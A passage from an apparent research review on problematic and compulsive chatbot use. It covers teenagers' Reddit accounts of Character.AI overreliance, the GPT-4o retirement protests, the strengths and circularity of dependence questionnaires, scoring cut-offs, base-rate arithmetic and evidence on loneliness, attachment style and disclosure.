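Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 until November 2025, when it began to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied posts from before that change. They searched the app's main Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", used a language model to pick out writers aged 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts. One researcher coded the posts and reviewed the coding decisions with the team.

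When the teenagers gave a reason for starting, it was usually emotional. They used the app to cope with distress (39 posts), to feel less lonely (24) or for help with their mental health (13). Some created a bot to stand in for a missing or unkind parent. Only 18 posts mentioned creativity or boredom. Shen and colleagues found more role play than companionship, but the two teams were classifying different things. A teenager who role-plays scenes with an invented father, for example, may be doing it for comfort.

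Several teenagers said their use began innocently. One used the app now and then until they became depressed, and then used it every day. It is unclear from this account whether the depression drove the use or the chatbot deepened the depression. Another was shocked to find they had used the app for 89 hours in one week.

Namvarpour and colleagues then looked for Griffiths's six components of addiction and found them all. Conflict was the most prominent, with 60 posts expressing frustration at being unable to stop and 40 describing putting the app before everything else. Some teenagers skipped classes or meals to use it. Fifteen posts described a relapse, and several of these writers had deleted and reinstalled the app many times.

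This is weaker evidence of addiction than it first appears, because the search terms favoured posts that already used the language of addiction and the coding began with the six components as its categories. Griffiths also requires all six components in the same person, but here they appeared across the posts as a whole. The accounts of failed attempts to stop are more persuasive because they are evidence of lost control whether or not the other components are present.

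Forty posts described a moment of realisation. One writer had spent a whole summer talking to AI and was no closer to a real romance. Eighteen posts said that use gradually fell once friends, a job or a relationship took up more of the writer's life, and one writer saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. Another 17 said that use fell because content filters had made the app dull.

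The teenagers who drifted away fit the compensatory account of internet use. But one person in Shen and colleagues' study turned to Character.AI to escape an isolating job and still could not stop after leaving the job, which is closer to the habit that I-PACE describes. Each account may be right about different people.

### Losing GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about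 two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. Two coders read every post, and their agreement was high. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person called the model a partner in their creative business. Another regretted never having said goodbye to a chatbot named Hugh.

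Many posters were angry at how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights, but not significantly more likely to mention grief. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag through to March 2026 and used a language model to code 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent.

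Little of this is evidence of withdrawal in the addiction sense. The protesters missed one particular model, and anyone who simply needed to chat could still have used GPT-5. Some grieved and others were annoyed at losing a good product, but wanting a companion or a favourite tool back does not show that a person had lost control of using it. This argument is not conclusive, because a replacement that felt colder might also fail to satisfy a craving.

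The study of teenagers on Character.AI blurs this distinction. Its withdrawal category includes 22 posts from users upset by updates or deleted bots, but only five from people who kept thinking about the app after they quit. The person whose chest hurt whenever they did anything other than chat is a clearer example of withdrawal.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who role-played as a prince with a female knight as his protector. He noticed that he was thinking about that world constantly, uninstalled the app and felt empty. The emptiness might be grief for the knight, withdrawal from the role play, or both. Knowing whether he had tried to stop before, and whether a different character would have eased the feeling, would help distinguish them.

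Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts on five forums about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. Those who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck repeatedly trying to restore the companion they remembered. This can look compulsive, but it is also a reasonable response to a change that might still be reversed.

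### Where the types meet the two pathways

Pseudosocial companionship closely fits the emotional pathway, which runs from loneliness to attachment to trouble leaving. The epistemic rabbit hole is the nearest match to the rational pathway because it starts with quick, useful answers. But the rational pathway also involves reliance, and someone who asks a chatbot questions all night may not have handed over any work or decisions to it. Curiosity, or anxiety about not knowing, could explain the behaviour as well as usefulness does.

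The two pathways also overlap. In Lai's sample, 93 of the 192 posts that described practical dependence on GPT-4o also expressed attachment to it. Wu found something similar: 63% of posts in which users valued the model for personalised help or a history of working together also cited trust or the relationship. Working with a model on a task for a long time may itself make users attached to it.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inferred signs of addiction from 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions on seven Reddit forums. Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were often associated with mood modification. Disruption to daily life was more often associated with chatbots acting as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%), although users credited these roles with practical benefits. A practical purpose therefore doesn't guarantee against harm, though people whose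 lives are already in disorder may also be more likely to want a coach.

Role play fits neither pathway well, although it is the largest of Shen and colleagues' types. Escaping a bad day resembles the start of the emotional pathway, but the next step is attachment, and a role player may run dozens of characters without being attached to any. Role play is also somewhat useful, and one teenager liked being able to create stories without writing everything. But many role players seem to be drawn mainly by the story itself, which they can continue or restart whenever they like. A questionnaire covering only loneliness and usefulness could miss why they keep coming back.

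## Measuring problematic use

Researchers cannot tell from forum posts how common problematic use is, so they also use questionnaires and, where companies allow it, chat logs. Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires on problematic use of chatbots, each supported by only a few studies. Most produce a single total score, and researchers treat a higher score as a sign of a more serious problem. This inference is often unreliable because many items describe heavy or enthusiastic use rather than harm.

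### Scales built on addiction criteria

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) has 11 items based on the American criteria for internet gaming disorder. They cover preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict and mood modification. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The developers tested the scale on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Those with higher scores tended to spend more time on ChatGPT and to be more depressed, and men scored higher than women. A later study of 391 adults validated a Turkish version with the same 11 items. Vasiliu gives the maximum score as 55, but 11 items with a maximum of four points each total only 44, so it is worth checking how each study calculated its scores before comparing them.

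Some shorter scales are adapted from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has one item for each of Griffiths's six components of addiction. People rate how often in the past year they have, for example, become restless or troubled when they could not use social media, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-item adaptation for chatbots, the Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence scale (PUCAI-6), which researchers have often used to study links between problematic use and loneliness or social anxiety.

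Other researchers have reworded a six-item scale of this kind to cover generative AI in general. One item in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, a survey of 677 people, reads "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success." Agreeing with this item is good evidence of lost control. An item in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* reads "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more", which could also describe someone who keeps discovering new uses for it. Both surveys average the six answers into one score, so strong agreement with the second item can offset disagreement with the first.

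Bergen-style scales take a minute to complete and allow comparison with a large body of research on social media. Their main weakness is circularity. Researchers who insert "chatbot" into a list of addiction symptoms and find that some people agree with the items have not shown that chatbot use is an addiction. Dagnino and colleagues make this objection to most of the scales they reviewed, which assume without testing that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming. The borrowed items may also miss what is new about chatbots. For example, none of Griffiths's six components covers preferring a chatbot's company to other people's.

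### Scales that separate kinds of dependence

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, combined older questionnaires with interviews. They asked 64 Chinese college students how dependent they felt on conversational AI, and interviewed the 31 who rated themselves highest. From this material they wrote 51 items and gave them to 547 students. Factor analysis reduced the list to 20 items in four groups, and the answers of another 687 students fitted the same four groups reasonably well:

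- Uncontrollability: frequent use and a growing need for more.
- Withdrawal symptoms: unpleasant feelings when the chatbot is unavailable, for instance because a server has crashed.
- Mood modification: using the chatbot to feel better.
- Negative impact: conflict with relationships and other activities, and a decline in the person's own abilities.

The name of the "uncontrollability" factor is misleading. Chen and colleagues built the factor from what interviewed students said about salience and tolerance, so a high score may reflect heavy use more than failed attempts to stop.

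Among 892 students, all four factors were associated with poor sleep, depression, anxiety, stress and difficulties with friends, family and study, but only withdrawal symptoms and negative impact were associated with lower wellbeing. Scoring the factors separately is useful because a total score would have hidden this difference. However, negative impact and everyday difficulties are associated partly because both questionnaires ask about strained relationships and trouble with work or study.

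Chen and colleagues describe dependence among Chinese students as "relatively high", but this is hard to interpret because nobody has established a normal score. They tested the scale only on a convenience sample of Chinese students, and they call for studies of teenagers, working adults and other cultures.

In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 items based on the ideas in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* instead of the addiction criteria. They gave the items to 526 people in the UK, who answered about the language model they used most. They used half of the sample to find the structure of the answers and the other half to check it. They kept twelve items, in two subscales of six. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option.

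Instrumental dependency means relying on the model for decisions and mental work. A typical item is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions." Relationship dependency means treating the model as company, as in "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." The UK participants averaged about 3.5 per item for instrumental dependency and 2.4 for relationship dependency.

The two subscales are distinct but closely related. A two-factor model fitted the answers far better than a one-factor model, but the subscales barely passed one common test of separation. That test requires each factor to explain more of the variation in its own items than it shares with the other factor, and for instrumental dependency the figures were 50.4% and 50.3%. A second test showed a clearer separation. People who rely on a chatbot for decisions therefore often treat it as company too, which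 fits the overlap that Lai and Wu found among people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o.

LLM-D12 measures what people depend on a chatbot for, not whether their use is problematic. None of its items covers failed attempts to cut down, or damage to sleep, work or relationships. The original 26 included one on self-control: "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding." Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped it because answers to it did not correlate consistently with the rest of the scale. They accept that a high score does not necessarily indicate dysfunction. The widower who talks to a companion chatbot every night would score high on relationship dependency and Hailey on instrumental dependency, but only Hailey's use is problematic.

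Researchers have since validated the scale in Arabic, Spanish and Turkish. Tran and colleagues found the same two factors among 386 people in Spain. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues found them among 387 people in Turkey (*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version*, 2026), but only after removing an item about using the model solely as a tool. This left 11 items, so Turkish total scores are not directly comparable with British ones. In these versions, as in the original, scores had little or no association with need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking.

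The repeated result is good evidence that the two kinds of dependence differ, though members of the original team took part in both the Spanish and Turkish studies. The studies don't show what is normal in either country, because both admitted only people who used a language model daily or almost daily, or who felt they relied on one.

### Choosing an instrument

LLM-D12 is the best of these scales for distinguishing reliance on a chatbot for tasks from reliance on it for company, which makes it the best suited to research on the emotional and rational pathways. Chen and colleagues' scale is better for studying how dependence relates to students' sleep or wellbeing, provided researchers report its four factors separately. Bergen-style scales suit comparisons between chatbots and social media. The PCUS is a reasonable choice for studying whether ChatGPT use resembles gaming disorder, but its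 wording does not fit someone whose difficulty is with Replika.

Vasiliu describes an instrument for adolescents that has five items on dependence and 12 on motives for using a chatbot. The motives are escape, social contact, entertainment and getting things done. Two teenagers with the same dependence score may need different help if one uses a chatbot to escape from school and the other uses it out of boredom.

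None of these scales can be used to determine whether a particular person's use is problematic. Clinicians who use them should look at the individual answers, especially those about failed attempts to cut down and conflict with other parts of life, and then ask the person what happened.

### Defining one thing and measuring another

Dagnino and colleagues sorted most of the 37 studies they reviewed into three strands by how the researchers defined the problem. In the first, the problem is behavioural addiction or compulsive use. In the second, it is cognitive over-reliance, in which people hand so much thinking to AI that their own skills or judgement may suffer. In the third, it is psychological and emotional dependence, including one-sided relationships with a chatbot. Eight studies gave no clear definition.

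The reviewers then read the questionnaire items they could obtain and sorted the studies again by what those items measured. The two classifications often differed. Six studies defined the problem as emotional dependence, but only one of them used mainly emotional items, while four used items like those in an addiction scale. Of seven studies of cognitive over-reliance, two measured reliance, three measured addiction symptoms and two used a mixture or something unclear. About half of the studies of addiction and compulsive use had items that matched their definition. The sorting involved judgement, and Dagnino and colleagues acknowledge that others might have classified some studies differently.

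One questionnaire on students' dependence shows how the mixing happens. It included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which concerns control, and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which concerns attachment. It also included this item:

> "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information."

A student might agree with this item because ChatGPT is quicker than a library catalogue. The item measures a preference, so someone who closes the app at the end of the day and never thinks about it could agree too. The sum of the three answers could reflect compulsion, affection or convenience.

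A scale's name can also misdescribe what it measures. The five-item Dependence on Artificial Intelligence scale was first tested on 528 university students, and its components include the need to maintain an up-to-date image, seeking external validation and fear of becoming obsolete. A person might have all of these concerns and seldom use a chatbot, but five other studies in the review still used the scale. In another questionnaire, the factor called "functional dependence" mostly reflects trust in what the model writes.

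These mismatches affect the findings. One study reported on the relation between anxiety about AI and dependence on AI, but its two questionnaires had substantially overlapping items. Because both partly measured anxiety, their scores would be expected to correlate even if anxiety were unrelated to dependence. Similarly, a finding that lonely people score higher on "emotional dependence" may concern compulsive use if the items came from an addiction scale. It therefore helps to read the items before the abstract when relying on such a result.

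### One set of answers, two verdicts

Even with good items, researchers must decide which scores count as a problem. *Facebook addiction and its impact on depression* describes two common rules for Bergen scales. The conservative rule requires a score of 3 or more on all six items, while the liberal rule requires it on at least four.

Two invented people, a translator and a student, answer a Bergen-style questionnaire about chatbots as follows.

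| | Translator | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 4 | 2 |
| Tolerance | 4 | 2 |
| Mood modification | 3 | 2 |
| Withdrawal | 3 | 3 |
| Relapse | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **17** | **19** |
| Four of six at 3 or more | Problem | No problem |
| All six at 3 or more | No problem | No problem |
| Total of 18 or more | No problem | Problem |

The translator's answers count as problematic use under the four-of-six rule but not under the all-six rule. She scores high on thinking about the chatbot, using it more, feeling better for using it and missing it somewhat. But she has very rarely tried and failed to cut down, and her use seldom interferes with her life, so it is probably heavy rather than problematic.

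The student very often fails to cut down, and his work suffers. He needs help more than she does, but neither rule classifies him as a problematic user because he scores at least 3 on only three items. A cut-off based on the total score would include him and exclude her. But it would misclassify other people, such as someone who also reached 18 by answering 5 to the salience, tolerance and mood modification items and 1 to the rest.

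Researchers do not agree on a cut-off for the total score either. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses 18 out of 30 and notes that no cut-off has been universally validated. *Social media addiction* uses 19, based on a study of about 6,000 Hungarian adolescents.

Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, measured how much the rule matters in practice. They gave the Bergen social media scale to 573 adults in the UK and 474 in the US and scored each set of answers in four ways:

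| Rule | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| All six items at 4 or more | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Four of six at 4 or more | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| All six at 3 or more | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Four of six at 3 or more | 15.0% | 11.0% |

In the UK sample, about 20 times as many people thus counted as addicted under the most liberal rule as under the strictest. The study was about social media, but the chatbot versions have the same six-part structure and five-point answers.

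Cheng and colleagues preferred the most liberal rule because it agreed best with a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers. That method put 11.9% of the UK sample in a high-risk group. Judging by the published counts, the liberal rule identified about 94% of that group, and about a quarter of the people it flagged were not in the group. The paper seems to have swapped the labels for these two figures. The all-six rule at 3 or more identified only 43% of the group.

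The high-risk group and the rule are based on the same six answers, so their agreement shows only that two ways of sorting the answers are similar. Showing that the people in the group had lost control or come to harm would take an independent assessment, such as a clinical interview.

Their middle group, about a third of the UK sample, scored near the midpoint for salience, tolerance and mood modification but low for loss of control, withdrawal and conflict. These people resemble Charlton and Danforth's highly engaged players. In data from 190,335 school students, Maurage and Billieux likewise found that salience and tolerance formed a separate factor in most regions. They warn that using a single total score may inflate estimates of the prevalence of problematic social media use.

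### What a positive result means

Suppose researchers developed an accurate test for problematic chatbot use. It flags 90% of people who have the problem (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of people who don't (its specificity). Suppose also that 1% of the population has the problem and that 10,000 people take the test.

Of these, 100 people have the problem, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 do not have it, but the test wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495 people. In all, 585 people test positive, and only 90 of them, or about 15%, have the problem. In general:

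share of positives that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When a problem is rare, even an accurate test can produce more false positives than true ones, because its small error rate applies to a much larger group of people without the problem. A negative result is very reassuring, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who test negative have the problem.

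The share of positive results that are correct therefore depends on the setting. If a clinic gave the same test to its patients, and 20% of them had the problem, about 82% of the positives would be correct. A university that sent it to every student and treated each positive as a case would mostly be contacting students who didn't have the problem.

False positives also distort surveys. In the example, 5.85% of the population test positive, nearly six times the true figure of 1%. If researchers know a test's accuracy, they can correct for this:

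true prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 1%. The correction is not yet possible for chatbots, because sensitivity and specificity have to be measured against a trusted diagnosis, and no diagnostic manual contains one for problematic chatbot use. Dagnino and colleagues say that evidence that scores correspond to genuine impairment is among the field's greatest needs.

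### Estimates from chat logs

Chat logs avoid some of these difficulties because they record what people typed instead of what they remember or admit. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed such logs in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, March 2025), which also included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a randomised trial. Automated classifiers built on a language model searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, so no researcher had to read them.

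Emotional cues were rare in most people's conversations, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. Very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence. However, the study counts emotional language, and a person may write warmly to a chatbot without coming to harm. It also misses people like Hailey, who may revise an email for the tenth time without using any emotional words.

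OpenAI's later estimate is closer to a measure of harm, because the company looked for signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that came at the expense of the person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

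That figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of problematic attachment. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every thousand ordinary users, those errors would amount to 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the estimate. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the numbers considerably. On the other hand, the classifier can detect only what people write. Someone who has stopped seeing friends, or who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls the app, may never mention it to ChatGPT. A weekly figure also leaves out people whose difficulties surfaced in a different week.

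The estimate covers only apparent attachment to ChatGPT. It excludes compulsive checking, endless revision and handing every decision to the chatbot, unless the person also seems attached. It also excludes Replika and Character.AI, where attachment is part of the product and may well be more common. Outside researchers cannot check the figure because only OpenAI has the conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the exchange might distort a person's beliefs or lead them to judgements or actions that were not really their own. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but rates were higher in those about personal matters such as relationships. This figure cannot be compared with OpenAI's to show a trend, because it counts conversations,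 whereas OpenAI's counts people per week. The two figures also measure different problems, since a person can surrender their judgement in a single conversation without using the chatbot compulsively.

Logs would be more useful combined with other evidence. With a user's consent, researchers could compare the times of conversations with a sleep diary, or check whether use fell in the weeks when the person was trying to cut down. Dagnino and colleagues recommend adding records such as session length and number of prompts to surveys that follow people over time.

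### Why there is no trustworthy prevalence figure

Published estimates of problematic use range from 0.15% of users, in OpenAI's figures, to 76%, in the survey that classed that share as dependent. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents met the researchers' threshold for AI dependence, rising to 24% after a semester. Vasiliu also cites the survey of undergraduates in Zimbabwe, in which 33% showed addictive patterns.

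These figures cannot be meaningfully ranked because each measures something different. The study of adolescents, for example, used five items adapted from symptoms of smartphone addiction, whereas OpenAI counted signs of attachment in text. None of the figures estimates how many people have lost control of their chatbot use and suffer distress or harm as a result. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of scoring rule could have produced much of the variation even if all the surveys had used the same questionnaire.

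The samples are another obstacle. Of the 37 studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review, 20 recruited college or university students and 17 came from China. Students use chatbots heavily, have coursework they can hand to a chatbot and face regular deadlines, so their scores are a poor guide to use among retired people or tradespeople. Many surveys also recruit whoever is easiest to reach, and people who worry about their use may be more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about it.

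Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The rise from 17% to 24% among Chinese adolescents could have come from spreading dependence or from who dropped out of the study. The first wave had 5,057 participants and the second had 3,843, and if the teenagers who dropped out were less dependent than those who stayed, the percentage would have gone up even if nobody had changed. Chatbots also change between surveys, and more people may agree with an item about "using AI more and more" just because schools and employers have started to require it.

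A credible estimate would start with a random sample of the whole population, including people who do not use chatbots. Everyone in the sample would answer a short questionnaire. Clinicians who did not know the scores would then interview some people with high scores and some with low scores about loss of control, harm, duration and other explanations. If they interviewed only high scorers, they would not find the people the questionnaire misses, like the student in the example, and it would appear more accurate than it is. A second interview some months later would distinguish lasting problems from a bad term or a busy season at work. Neither Vasiliu nor Dagnino and colleagues describe such a study.

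## The emotional pathway: from unmet needs to attachment to compulsive use

The emotional pathway runs from an unmet need, through relief and attachment, to use that a person cannot stop. Nobody has yet followed a group of users through all these steps. Most researchers have surveyed users once and checked whether those who score high on one step also score high on the next.

These studies usually report standardised coefficients, written β. A β of 0.3 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure tend to be 0.3 standard deviations higher on the second, after allowing for the other measures in the model. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the association that runs through an intermediate variable. The term "effect" is conventional and does not imply a cause.

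### Loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem

A chatbot would appeal to people with social anxiety, a fear of being judged by others, because it doesn't judge them and, as *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* points out, it lets them set the pace. A person who dreads phone calls can rewrite a message to a chatbot five times, or leave in the middle of a conversation, without offending anyone.

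Low self-esteem may lead to the same place. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* (2025) reports a survey of 563 adult users, recruited through social media and through other participants. Those with lower self-esteem reported more problematic use (β = −0.276), even after the analysis allowed for social anxiety, escapism and flow. Escapism here means using a chatbot to forget troubles, and flow means becoming so absorbed in it that everything else drops away. Part of the association ran through these three states:

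| Route from self-esteem to problematic use | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Through social anxiety | −0.072 |
| Through escapism | −0.052 |
| Through flow | −0.032 |
| Through escapism, then flow | −0.023 |

The signs are negative because higher self-esteem went with less problematic use. The four routes add up to −0.179, or about 39% of the total association of −0.455. The route through social anxiety was the largest, but most of the association did not run through any of the three states. The researchers measured problematic use with five Bergen-style items, after removing the item about forgetting personal problems, which would have overlapped with escapism and inflated that route.

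The evidence on loneliness is less consistent. Hu, Mao and Kim (2023) found that social anxiety was linked to problematic use through loneliness and rumination (repeatedly going over the same worries). But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 666 Chinese users, found almost no direct association between loneliness and dependence (β = 0.016) after controlling for how humanlike and satisfying people found the chatbot.

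*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) used data from 114 American adults who reported their loneliness in June 2024 and answered questions about problematic use in August 2025. The correlation between the two was only 0.03 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When loneliness and problematic use were measured in the same survey, the correlation was 0.29. Loneliness may therefore accompany problematic use, or follow from it, without helping much to predict it. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

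Loneliness may also be linked less to how much people use chatbots than to how they compare chatbots with humans. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, a study from October 2026, loneliness was unrelated to how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they got from them. But lonelier people found chatbots easier to deal with than humans, and this link was clearer in the younger group.

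Emotional abuse at home may make some teenagers more vulnerable to dependence on AI. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a survey of adolescents, found that those who reported emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Anxiety accounted for only a small part of the link between abuse and dependence. A teenager whose parents belittle them might value a chatbot as a predictable, patient listener even if they are not especially anxious, but the survey did not measure loneliness or the teenagers' reasons for using AI.

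### Attachment style

Attachment style is a person's usual way of relating to those they are close to. People high in attachment anxiety worry about being abandoned and need a lot of reassurance, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable relying on others. Because attachment style is a trait of the person, it can predict chatbot use even if a bond with a chatbot is not attachment in the strict sense.

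Li and Liu surveyed 534 people for the preprint *The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots*. Anxiously attached people reported more social anxiety and more empathy towards the chatbot, both of which were associated with problematic use. For avoidant people, the main route to problematic use was social anxiety, and avoidance was not significantly and independently associated with empathy. This suggests that avoidant people use chatbots mostly to get away from other people, while anxious people are also drawn to the chatbot itself.

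PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults that tested whether an emotional bond with the chatbot links attachment anxiety to problematic use, and whether a tendency to see AI as humanlike strengthens that link. Yan accepts that these variables are related but does not think the survey shows the order in which they arise, since insecurity might come before chatbot use, develop alongside it or reflect something nobody measured.

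Avoidance may matter more for work than for companionship. In *Attached to the Algorithm*, Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave the LLM-D12 questionnaire to 515 university staff and students who had used a language model. Dependence on the model for tasks and decisions was highest among people high in avoidance, while dependence on it for company was highest among those high in both avoidance and anxiety. An avoidant person may turn to ChatGPT for help with a report because they would otherwise have to ask a colleague, so even reliance on it for work can have an emotional cause.

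By contrast, the earlier *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction* (2024) found that attachment style was not significantly related to how or why people used ChatGPT. Both results could be true if attachment style affects how much a person comes to need a chatbot more than how much they use it. Changes in chatbots and their users since then may also explain the difference.

### Warmth and the feeling of being understood

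A vulnerable person is unlikely to become attached to a chatbot that seems like a search engine. Liu, Shih and colleagues examined this step using self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting freely), competence (acting effectively) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). They proposed that a humanlike chatbot satisfies these needs and so becomes difficult to give up. For example, a shy person may feel free to say what they like to it, able to express themselves well, and accepted by someone.

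Most of the 666 participants used companion apps such as Xingye, Maoxiang and Replika, and two-thirds mainly wanted role play, a virtual romance or psychological support. The more humanlike they found the chatbot, the more it satisfied their needs (β = 0.569), and the more it satisfied their needs, the more dependent they were (β = 0.317). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.180. The direct association between finding the chatbot humanlike and being dependent on it was more than twice as large (β = 0.385), so satisfied needs explain only part of the link.

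Some of this association comes from overlapping wording in the two scales. The anthropomorphism scale includes an item about whether the companion can understand and respond appropriately to the user's emotions, and the dependence scale includes "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person." Anyone who agrees with the first will tend to agree with the second, whether or not they could stop using the app. The dependence scale also has good items on failed attempts to cut down and difficulty controlling use, but the analysis combined all six items into one score.

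Loneliness seemed to make satisfying chatbot conversations riskier. The coefficient linking satisfied needs to dependence was about 0.23 among less lonely people and about 0.41 among lonelier people. This may be because lonely people have nothing to replace a good conversation with a chatbot, while people with friends can treat it as an extra.

However, the difference was not significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five companion apps named in the survey (β = 0.057, p = 0.083). It was strongest among the 83 who used something else, and the estimates for Xingye and Character.AI were slightly in the opposite direction. If loneliness made companionship riskier in general, the pattern should have been clear on the apps built for companionship. Liu, Shih and colleagues therefore consider the difference less robust than their main associations.

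### Relief, escape and disclosure

People who use a chatbot to feel better have a reason to come back. In August 2024, Suh and colleagues measured four motives for using AI. All four predicted problematic use a year later, with correlations of 0.51 for social contact, 0.43 for escape, 0.42 for entertainment and 0.31 for practical purposes. People with any escape motive scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than people with none, as did people with any social motive. The sample was too small to show that one motive mattered more than another.

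How people used AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Emotional use, meaning use to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency. For escape motives, the figures were 52% and 17%. Even for practical motives, emotional use accounted for most of the link. Suh and colleagues caution that such percentages are unstable in a sample this size.

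The questionnaire is another reason for caution. Suh and colleagues adapted it from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom, so emotional use and problematic use overlap by definition. They also left out the item on failed attempts to cut down, the clearest sign of lost control, to avoid repeating questions from elsewhere in the survey. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint, so the results mostly describe differences among people without a serious problem.

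People can also return to chatbots because they enjoy them. Kardefelt-Winther's compensatory account focuses on escape from bad feelings, but the survey of 563 users also measured flow, because an enjoyable conversation can absorb someone who has nothing to escape from. Flow was itself associated with problematic use, but the path from low self-esteem through flow to problematic use was among the smallest in the table.

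*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that confiding in a chatbot deepens the bond. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. People who confided more at the start still confided more a year later (β = 0.14), but they did not use the app more intensively (β = −0.03), and any increase in their use of it for companionship was small and not significant (β = 0.08). The reverse order had more support, because people who used the app more intensively at the start later confided in it more (β = 0.28) and used it more for companionship (β = 0.32).

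Some people seem to become emotionally involved with a chatbot because they already use it a lot, whatever first brought them to it, which complicates the pathway. For example, a teenager might install Character.AI to talk to a cartoon villain and, some months later, tell the character about their parents' divorce.

Disclosure may also be less beneficial with a chatbot than with a friend. In earlier work by the same team, companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially among people who disclosed a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that disclosure between people tends to have the opposite effect. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that relieves loneliness briefly but doesn't meet a person's long-term needs. A chatbot may fall short because it has no life of its own to confide in return.

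### From attachment to preference

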